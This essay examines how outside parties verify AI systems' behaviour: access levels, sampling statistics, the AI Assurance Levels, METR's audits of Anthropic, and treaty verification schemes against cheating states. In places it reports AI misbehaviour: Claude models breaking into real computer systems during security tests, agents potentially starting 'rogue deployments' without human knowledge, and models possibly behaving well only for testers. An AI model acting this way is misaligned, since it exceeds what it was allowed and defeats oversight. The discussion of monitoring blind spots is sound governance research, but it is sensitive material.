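# Verifying AI systems' behaviour in stages, and what each stage costs in privacy and security

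## What it means to verify an AI system's behaviour

Verification, in AI governance, means confirming a claim about an AI system or its use when someone else controls that system. Most such claims come from the companies that build the leading models. A company may claim that its newest model cannot help an amateur make a nerve agent, or that a filter screens every conversation for attempts to make one. States may come to make such claims too, for instance by assuring a rival that they have trained no model above an agreed size. The verifier is whoever wants the claim confirmed, such as an auditor, a regulator or the rival state. The inspected party is the developer, data-centre operator or state behind the claim, and it holds the model, the records and the machines.

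Verifying AI systems' behaviour is a young and largely voluntary practice. In early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A clearer example of such work is the March 2026 review by METR, an outside evaluation group, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR could read the unredacted report because Anthropic agreed to share it.

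### Two senses of the word

"Verification" has an older meaning in computer science, which Trager (2025) contrasts with the newer one in a short talk, *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*. In the older sense, engineers examine a system they control. They can open it, run it again and change it, and their question is close to "did I build this correctly?" In the newer sense, someone else controls the system and signals to the verifier that it has certain properties. This task has all the technical difficulties of the older one, and the signal may also be false.

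Trager cares about the newer sense of verification for a strategic reason. Competing developers trade safety against performance, if only because a product earns nothing while it is being tested. If someone finds a way to make systems safer at every level of performance, competitors may use the gain to increase performance and end up little safer than before. If each could confirm that the others were holding back, each could hold back too without falling behind. This argument is based on a sketched graph without data, and it applies mainly to rivals. A hospital buying an AI system has simpler reasons to want the maker's claims confirmed.

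*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation. It defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. It defines evaluation as measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it, and uses "audit" for work that does both. Under these definitions, an outside laboratory that measures how well a model writes malicious code is evaluating the model. To verify a claim the company made, the laboratory must also be able to compare its result with that claim and know that it tested the model the claim was about.

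### What people claim

Claims about behaviour fall into four kinds, and evidence for one kind can be useless for another.

Some claims about an AI system's behaviour concern what the model can do when a capable person tries hard to get it to do it. Others concern how the model tends to behave in ordinary use, such as whether it deceives the people it works for. These can differ, since a model may be able to write a convincing scam but almost never do so. Other claims concern which model is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a state that promises to share access to a particular model, whose partners would need to know that the answers they receive come from that model and not a weaker one. Still other claims concern which safeguards the operator applied, such as filters on what users type or automatic checks on what the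 model writes back.

Testing a public product bears on all four but settles few of them. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier who finds a public model easy to misuse cannot tell from its answers whether the safeguards were too weak from the start or whether someone later trained them away. A dishonest operator might also recognise the tester from the prompts or the internet address and make the model behave well for the test, though recognising tests may be hard. Public testing also doesn't cover systems the public never sees, such as a model running a large disinformation campaign.

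That last gap is the difference between declared use, which is computing that the inspected party has reported, and undeclared use, which is computing that it has not. Baker and colleagues, who write about treaties between states, give the verifier a separate task for each. For declared use, the verifier has to confirm that the reported training or operation took place as described and met the rules. Auditing declared models, however accurately, cannot rule out undeclared ones. To do that, the verifier has to account for the computing done in known data centres and satisfy itself that there are no hidden ones. The scheme covers only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of specialised chips working for several months. Baker and colleagues reckon that the whole arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will go wherever detection is least likely.

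### How much the verifier sees

People usually describe how much of a model a verifier can see by the colour of a box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sets out three levels of access, drawing on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024).

With black-box access, the verifier sends the model questions and sees only its outputs. Developers can widen this access by offering a version that has not been trained to refuse requests, or by showing the written reasoning that precedes an answer. But nobody can try every possible question, and the result depends heavily on the tester's skill at choosing them. With grey-box access, the verifier also sees some internals or records, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and may be able to train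 the model further on chosen data to bring out abilities it does not normally show. With white-box access, the verifier can see all the internals, including the model's internal state as it works and the gradients, which show how a change in any of its internal numbers would alter the result.

Each step exposes more about the model. A skilled analyst may work out details of a model's size and design from just the probabilities it assigns to words, and may be able to reconstruct parts of the model itself with white-box access. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of this risk by having evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's own servers.

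Outside evaluators often get black-box access and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators also depend on information that they cannot check. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The assurance was useful, but it came from the company being evaluated.

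Deeper access mostly helps a verifier check claims about what a model can do and how it tends to behave. It helps much less with checking which model is running, because a verifier who has seen every number inside one model can't tell from that whether customers are talking to that model or another.

### Keeping secrets and keeping records honest

Verifying an AI system's behaviour requires both confidentiality and integrity, which discussions of "secure" checking tend to confuse. Confidentiality means keeping models, data and personal information from people not entitled to see them. Integrity means assurance that nobody has altered the records, the software or the measurements.

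A verification procedure can protect secrets without giving reliable results, or the reverse. A company could run the verifier's tests without leaking any secrets, but run them on the wrong model. It could also hand over complete and accurate logs that expose its customers' private data. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference with Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties combine private data inside a program they have both inspected in advance. The inspected party wants assurance that nobody will steal its model, while the verifier wants assurance that the tests will run faithfully. The verifier also needs to keep its test questions secret, since an inspected party that sees them beforehand can prepare for them.

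### Three hundred sessions

A small calculation shows how these needs collide. Suppose a company claims that its assistant obeys some rule, and that in fact 1% of sessions break it. A verifier draws 300 sessions at random and reads them. Each has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance of seeing at least one violation is therefore

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

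A sample of 300 sessions is about as informative for a total of ten million as for a hundred thousand, which is why sampling is so attractive. However, a sample with no violations shows only that the violation rate is probably below about 1%. A company with ten million sessions a day and a violation rate of 0.5% has 50,000 violations a day, and more than one in five samples of 300 would include none of them.

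For rarer violations the numbers get worse quickly. The sample needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the rate.

| Share of sessions that break the rule | Chance that 300 sessions include a violation | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |

Some of the worst violations are even rarer. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. If each incident appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of them.

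The 95% figure also depends on the logs being complete, because no sample, however large, can reveal a violation in a file left out of them. Anthropic missed a separate batch of affected transcripts in its first review and found a fourth incident only through a wider scan. The company was searching its own records and had every reason to find what was there, whereas an inspected party with something to hide could leave a batch out on purpose.

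The draw also has to be random. If the company picks the sessions, or can guess which ones the verifier will pick, the calculation no longer applies. The reader also has to recognise a violation when they see one. A reader who misses half of the violations in effect halves their rate, and the chance of catching one drops from 95% to about 78%. If the reader wrongly flags a few innocent sessions, a real but small problem becomes hard to tell from false alarms.

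Someone has to read 300 private sessions, or 30,000 if the violation occurs only once in 10,000 sessions, and people tell these systems about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' unreleased products. Software can do much of the reading. In its wider search, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a cruder scan had flagged. This reduces how much people read, but an outsider who relied on the result would be trusting Anthropic for both the logs and the reviewer, and the reviewer was a version of the model under suspicion.

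### A rule and its purpose

Even if the verifier overcomes all of this and confirms that the inspected party kept the rule every time, that does not show that the rule prevents the harm. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this about their own proposals. Confirming that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, or that the model scored below a given mark on a test of dangerous abilities, does not show whether the limit or the mark was the right one.

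A limit on computing power is the clearest case of a rule that stands in for another, a limit on dangerous ability. As chips and training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing, so the threshold needs regular revision. A verifier who checks compliance perfectly will still not notice that the threshold is out of date. Scale is also a stand-in for danger. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, partly because overseeing smaller users would be intrusive, but they concede that a dangerous deployment may not have to be large. A rule can also catch harmless work.

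Better rules do not remove the need for verification, though. A regulator with a perfect set of tests might still have no way to run them without exposing the model, or might not know that the model exists.

### Where the idea came from, and where people part

Early work on AI governance already raised the concern that verification could leak technical secrets. Dafoe (2018), in the research agenda *AI Governance*, asked whether builders could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities, so that inspectors might examine what a system was for while learning less about how it worked. Dafoe offered no method for doing this.

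Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) collected methods for checking AI developers' claims. AI companies had published many ethical principles that no outsider could check, so Brundage and colleagues asked for claims precise enough to be false, with evidence that bears on how likely they are to be true. "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" comes close to that standard, unlike a promise to act in line with society's interests. They did not seek mathematical proof, which is what engineers mean by formal verification, and they acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified at all. Their institutional mechanisms included outside audits and rewards for people who report flaws. Their software mechanisms included audit trails, which record how a developer built and ran a system, and techniques for protecting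 private data during machine learning. For hardware, they wanted secure chips and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

Much of the later work develops one of these mechanisms, and the debate is now over how far and how fast to take them. There are four main views. Some people would start with the imperfect checks available today and raise the standard over time. Brundage and colleagues drew up their AI Assurance Levels for this approach, with four grades of how much confidence an audit supports. Others would rely only on checks that hold up against someone determined to cheat. A more sceptical group thinks the drawbacks of closer checking are too great, partly because of the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance may also help a rival or a thief. Others hope for checks that reveal only a "yes" or "no" and keep the evidence secret.

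Many authors combine parts of several views. Miles Brundage is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends starting from the best of current practice. He also co-wrote the study by Baker and colleagues, which looks for checks that would work against a state determined to hide its activities, without revealing that state's secrets. Trager, who wants agreements that rivals can trust, also signed *Frontier AI Auditing*, which notes that signing did not mean endorsing every claim in it.

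## The case for starting with imperfect checks and raising the standard

People who would start with today's imperfect checks argue that the alternative is to take each company's word. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) quotes Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Brundage says that nobody forces the companies to work with independent experts, so they "kind of write their own rules". By contrast, anyone who buys a vacuum cleaner can rely on an independent laboratory to have tested the battery.

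Outside reviewers can help before they have looked at anything, because gathering records for someone else is a good way to find out which ones are missing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first scan for break-ins left out a set of transcripts, which the company noticed while assembling files to share with METR. This is a single case, and Anthropic might have noticed the set anyway.

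Supporters also expect methods to improve with use. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding gold one. Many of the questions a gold standard has to settle are mundane, such as whether auditors should use company laptops so that the company's own security protects their work. Such questions are hard to settle without trying the options, so Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to begin trials of stricter audits with existing methods and to document what fails.

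Claims also differ in how much scrutiny they need. A firm choosing software to summarise its meetings can accept some chance that an audit was wrong, but a state that limits its own AI programme because of a rival's promise needs much more assurance. Brundage and colleagues think a single kind of audit would be too weak for cases like the state's or too burdensome for cases like the firm's. They would also like auditing to begin before a disaster forces it. Approval of medicines before sale became mandatory only after a sulfanilamide preparation killed more than 100 people in 1937.

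### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels are meant to match the amount of scrutiny to the stakes. A high level does not necessarily mean that a company's safeguards are good, since an auditor could be highly confident that they are terrible. Auditors at each level also have the access that the lower levels provide. The table summarizes the scheme that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026.

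| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **Access** | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use; interviews across departments | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Tamper-evident logs from all the machines; inspections of sites at short notice |
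| **Methods** | Private tests for dangerous abilities; some attempts to break the safeguards; document review | Repeating a sample of the company's own tests; extensive attempts to break the safeguards; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Automatic monitoring of models and computing use; review of major decisions as they happen | Signed statements from hardware about the software it is running; taking sample chips apart to look for tampering; several independent audit teams |
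| **Can detect** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; staff not following policy in the areas examined | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| **Cannot detect** | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or chips | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
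| **Example conclusion** | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's ability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure | The computing records show no undisclosed training run above the agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion |
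| **Rough cost** | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| **Feasible from** | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, where auditors start looking for fraud as well as error. At AAL-1 they take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 they gather most of the evidence themselves, but still assume the company is not actively deceiving them and that the parts they sampled resemble the rest. At AAL-3 they no longer assume good faith, but the audit still depends on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expects the company to exploit every opening would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 for that person and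 describe its findings as "treaty-grade".

Higher levels also cover more of the company. An audit's findings can be correct for what it examined but not hold for the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The auditor may test only the best-behaved of a company's many models. The company may keep the same model but loosen a filter or give it a new tool. Or it may protect its stored models poorly even though its public service is well guarded, so that a thief can run a stolen copy without filters. AAL-1 rules out only a few of these errors, and in some other industries it wouldn't count as an audit.

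Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leaders, perhaps those within three months of the best. They say their cost estimates have "very high uncertainty". The figure for AAL-4 looks low for a programme of surprise inspections, dismantled chips and several audit teams, which nobody has yet run. The dates are estimates of when an audit at each level would become possible, not of when a company would agree to one. Those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 also assume that large investments begin soon after January 2026.

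### What audits had reached by late 2026

The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that Google gave outside testers at most black-box access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and that OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was based on greater access. Its evaluators read both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits.

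Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security measures.

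The four companies had no right of approval over that report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. However, any of them could have left the pilot without public notice before approving the release of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. METR also admits that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement calls, including how hard it resisted redactions.

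METR's deepest work so far took place at Anthropic that autumn. It sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, largely because of help from AI. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

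The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by acknowledging that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

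By the table's definitions, this assessment comes closest to AAL-2. Its length, interviews and computing data fit that level, but its limited access to systems does not. METR also mainly examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also cover safeguards and how staff decide on releases. The forecast that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 may have been right, but the best example by late 2026 only partly met that level. No known audit had reached AAL-3, and early 2027 now looks too soon for it.

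Even the shallower reviews produced some disagreement with the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes called a later report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was still that the risk was low. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not.

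Access to private documents can also show where a public statement is incomplete. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less certain in its confidential report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was accurate but incomplete, and outsiders could not have known this without the private report.

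Some critics think all this falls short of a real check. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority at Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. A team of two and a half people supports the first complaint. The third is the hardest to answer within a voluntary system, because a company can withdraw even deep access when the findings are unwelcome.

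### Starting with reports and records

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by independent scientists who advise the UN, takes a similar approach to checks between countries. It concentrates on computing power, because advanced AI needs a great deal of it and inspectors can count the chips. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. In principle, designers could build checks into the chips, so that the hardware would confirm facts about a training run without the developer having to share anything else. But the Board expects sophisticated versions to take a few years to develop and install across enough of the world's computing, so it proposes an incremental approach that begins with self-reporting, cryptographic audit trails, or both.

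A cryptographic audit trail makes records difficult to alter later without detection. In a simple version, the developer computes a short code from each record as it is made and gives the code to the verifier. The code reveals nothing useful about the record, but if the developer later changes the record, the two no longer match. The verifier still can't tell from the code whether the record was true when it was written.

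The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a self-reporting system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company that supplies the computing power checks that the developer has done so before granting access. At first this would apply only to large training runs. The supplier's check makes the system stronger than self-reporting alone, but a developer that owns its data centres has no outside supplier, and a developer might also rent computing power in a country outside the scheme. The board says that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight.

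No one knows how long these first measures would have to serve. The experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree about whether rival states could ever rely on checks built into hardware. Some think such checks could be in production at scale within two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while others think they are impossible. This disagreement is a good reason to start with measures that need no new chips, but it also weakens the promise to raise the standard later. If reliable hardware checks are impossible, states that agreed to weak checks while waiting for them would need another way to raise the standard.

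### Planning for the worst case

Some nuclear specialists object to judging verification by the worst case. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. Governments cannot dismiss the worst scenarios when a technology could have terrible consequences. In AI, these scenarios include a superintelligent system escaping control and a rival reaching a decisive ability first. Uncertainty about what the rival can do then pushes governments into costly responses. By this reasoning, a check is useful if it reduces that uncertainty, even if some remains.

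Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is secretly breaking an agreement, and has a check that would catch half of all violations and never accuses an honest party. If the check finds nothing, the chance of a violation falls to

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

If a second check of the same quality, with independent blind spots, also finds nothing, the government's estimate falls to about 6%. Together the two checks cut the estimate by more than two-thirds, though neither is impressive by itself.

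The calculation assumes that a cheat has an even chance of being caught. A rival who knows which violations the check misses will choose one of those, and then a clean result leaves the estimate at 20%. The case for imperfect checks is therefore stronger against carelessness, or against a cheat who does not know the check's blind spots, than against someone who has studied it. For some dangers, a government might find even 6% far too high. Panda does not treat better technology as the whole answer, since the main obstacles to strong verification in nuclear arms control have been political.

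### A weak pass that looks like a strong one

The main objection to starting with weak checks is that people may mistake them for strong ones. A company that passes an AAL-1 audit can tell customers that independent auditors examined its model and found no serious problem. The claim would be true, but few customers would realise that the auditors had no way to detect deliberate concealment. Financial auditing has long had this problem. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" between the public, which thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, and auditors, who promise much less. A company whose reputation has already benefited from a pass may also see little reason to pay for a harder test.

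Brundage, who shares part of this worry, wants enough demand to build the profession, but not so much that auditors produce "zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. The six companies that agreed in early December 2026 to hire auditors by the end of the month have left themselves little time to choose carefully.

The reply is that auditors should make clear how much assurance each report provides. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assurance level, what the auditors examined, what they left out and why, and any reservations. If a company refused access, the auditors should report that, and if it had no good reason, they should draw an unfavourable conclusion. The public may see only a summary, but it should still give the audit's scope and assurance level, and the auditor should confirm that it is fair. Auditors should also list the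 assumptions their findings depend on, for example that the tested model has the same filters as the one customers use.

Findings should expire, too, because AI companies change their models, filters and tools so often that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate should specify the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and should lapse or drop to a lower grade when any of these changes materially. Some certificates could have an end date. Auditors might review slow-moving matters such as company governance once or twice a year, and again whenever a company trains or releases a model. They would need automatic monitoring for things that can change overnight, such as how a public service responds.

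It is hard to decide which changes to a system are material enough to void its certificate, and there is no agreed answer. If every adjusted filter voids the certificate, auditors will spend nearly all their time renewing certificates. If only a new model voids it, a company could weaken its safeguards for months while still certified.

METR already follows some of this advice. Its recent reports state what access it had and what the companies could redact, and the report on its pilot with four companies gives the exact dates covered. METR also warned that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, so readers know not to rely on the finding for long. Speed is a problem, however. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, the date it describes. It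 agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of that date, though it finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Clear labels will help regulators and insurers, who can insist on a particular level and refuse an expired certificate. They will be less help to customers who see only the word "audited" in an advertisement. Labels also depend on auditors grading their own work honestly. Brundage and colleagues want an official body to inspect auditors and withdraw their credentials if necessary, but they expect this to take time because it would need new laws in the main countries. Until then, they rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

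## The case for relying only on checks that withstand a determined cheat

A grade on a certificate is of little use to a government deciding whether to hold back its best AI models in return for a rival's promise to do the same. If the rival is lying, the government may permanently lose its lead. Some people therefore think rivals will restrain themselves only if the checks would catch a cheat who has a state's resources and has studied how the checks work.

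Many people inside AI companies say they already face this problem. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing the automation of AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that American companies and policymakers fear a one-sided slowdown would give China the lead.

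### Why rivals would not rely on a promise

Better safety research might not solve this, because competitors can use the gain to release models sooner, as Trager argues. Suppose two companies each test a new model for six months before release, which leaves a 2% chance of a serious failure. Researchers then invent a better testing method. With it, six months of testing would cut the risk to 0.5%, while three months would keep it at 2%. A company that cannot see its competitor's choice has good reason to choose three months, because the competitor may already have done so. Both then release sooner, and the public is no safer.

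Trager suggests that the companies that supply computing power could help competitors within one country check on one another, much as banks help financial regulators. Rival states have no supplier that both would trust to do this, so they need checks that work from outside.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits this argument. In February it dropped its central pledge on pausing training, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said that stopping alone would help no one while competitors pressed ahead (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). In June it wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Both statements suit a company that wants to keep developing AI, so they are weak evidence of what it would do if good checks existed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa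 told Scientific American that the June proposal did not look like a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

Anthropic also explains why AI may be harder to verify than weapons. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and the equipment used for training has many innocent uses. A developer that continues in secret while others pause could take the lead. Earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build, and Anthropic doubts there is that much time.

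The size of that prize determines how good a check has to be. Let G be what a cheat gains by getting away with it, L what it loses if the verifier finds out, and p the chance that the verifier does. Cheating stops paying once

p > G ÷ (G + L).

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, a check that catches just over half of all violations is enough to deter a cheat. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the check has to catch more than 90%, and if it is 99 times the penalty, more than 99%. Harsher penalties can make up for weaker checks when less is at stake, but a government that expects AI to bring a decisive military advantage might fear no penalty, because it expects to become too powerful to punish.

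### A halt built around verification

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Verification is a key part of the agreement because the parties would not trust one another.

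The draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, somewhat less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, inspectors from both countries would have to be present and give written approval. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Someone who secretly trained a model on 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24.

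Those two years would shrink if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes two years to train on 16 chips today would take eight months with next year's methods and less than three months with methods from the year after. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or more efficient to train. Verifiers cannot meter research as they can meter chips, but perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Officials would interview these researchers and track where they work, and the United States and China would place auditors inside the organisations most likely to break the ban.

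The draft also says that if inspectors cannot get sufficient assurance about what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off and the inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. It is much easier to tell that a machine is off than to tell what it is computing. The rule also gives owners a strong reason to help develop better checks, since their chips earn nothing until those checks exist.

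The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it was not clear that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption has become harder to defend. By June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company put into production. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once models can do a substantial part of AI development, a halt must also control how people use existing models, and that this is harder to verify and more invasive.

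They also admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that the treaty would end the United States' lead, risk leaking sensitive information and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They therefore propose to reach the treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

### What could start now and what needs research

A year before the draft treaty, MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveyed the possible checks and how soon each would be ready. It assumed that the cheat would be a well-resourced state, and found that inspectors could start visiting data centres almost immediately to count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none left.

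Most of the other checks would need years of research. For example, chips could report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could make it report a false location. Other projects that need an early start include data centres that both sides trust and tamper-resistant processors that sit beside AI chips and monitor them. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of such a processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

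Access can often make up for missing technology. A state that cannot yet rely on a chip to report its location can send someone to check. This makes a strict agreement possible sooner, but it requires letting a rival's inspectors into the building. Monitoring a data centre's power use or network traffic avoids this, but MIRI's *Summary* of the survey, published in March 2026, warns that such checks are hard to make robust against deliberate evasion. A ban on large training runs would encourage cheats to spread the work over many small sites.

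### Four ways to cheat

Baker and colleagues offer the fullest design for checks that would work against a hostile state. They start with the ways a state could break an agreement on large-scale computing, and give the verifier a task for each.

- **False reports.** A state can report one computation and run another. The verifier has to confirm that each declared model or output came from the data, code and model that the state says it used.
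- **Honest reports of forbidden work.** A state can describe its work truthfully and hope that nobody notices a breach, such as banned biological data in a training set. The verifier has to test whether the declared work meets the rules.
- **Secret work on known machines.** A state can leave some of a declared data centre's computing out of its reports. The verifier has to account for nearly all the computing that the machines could have done.
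- **Hidden machines.** A state can use a data centre that it never declared, or a large number of chips scattered over many places. The verifier has to establish that no such stock exists.

A verifier who completes all four tasks has covered every large-scale use of AI chips. But if the checks catch 90% of violations in each of the other categories and only 20% of hidden chips, a sensible cheat will hide chips and succeed four times out of five. A state could also split its cheating between hidden and known chips so that neither part counts as large. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this by setting the limit for each task at, say, half the overall limit.

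### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each a set of similar methods that could cover all four of these tasks by itself if fully developed.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | AI chips keep signed records of what they run | Shows the computing directly | Attackers may break the chip's security, and flawed chips are costly to replace |
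| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data that passes between chips | Some versions work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and similar signs, and the verifier repeats a sample of the declared work | Works with existing chips | Imprecise, so small violations can hide in the margin of error |
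| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to the verifier | Simple, familiar and nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | The verifier questions staff and looks for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar | Depends on whether staff can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Needs no cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

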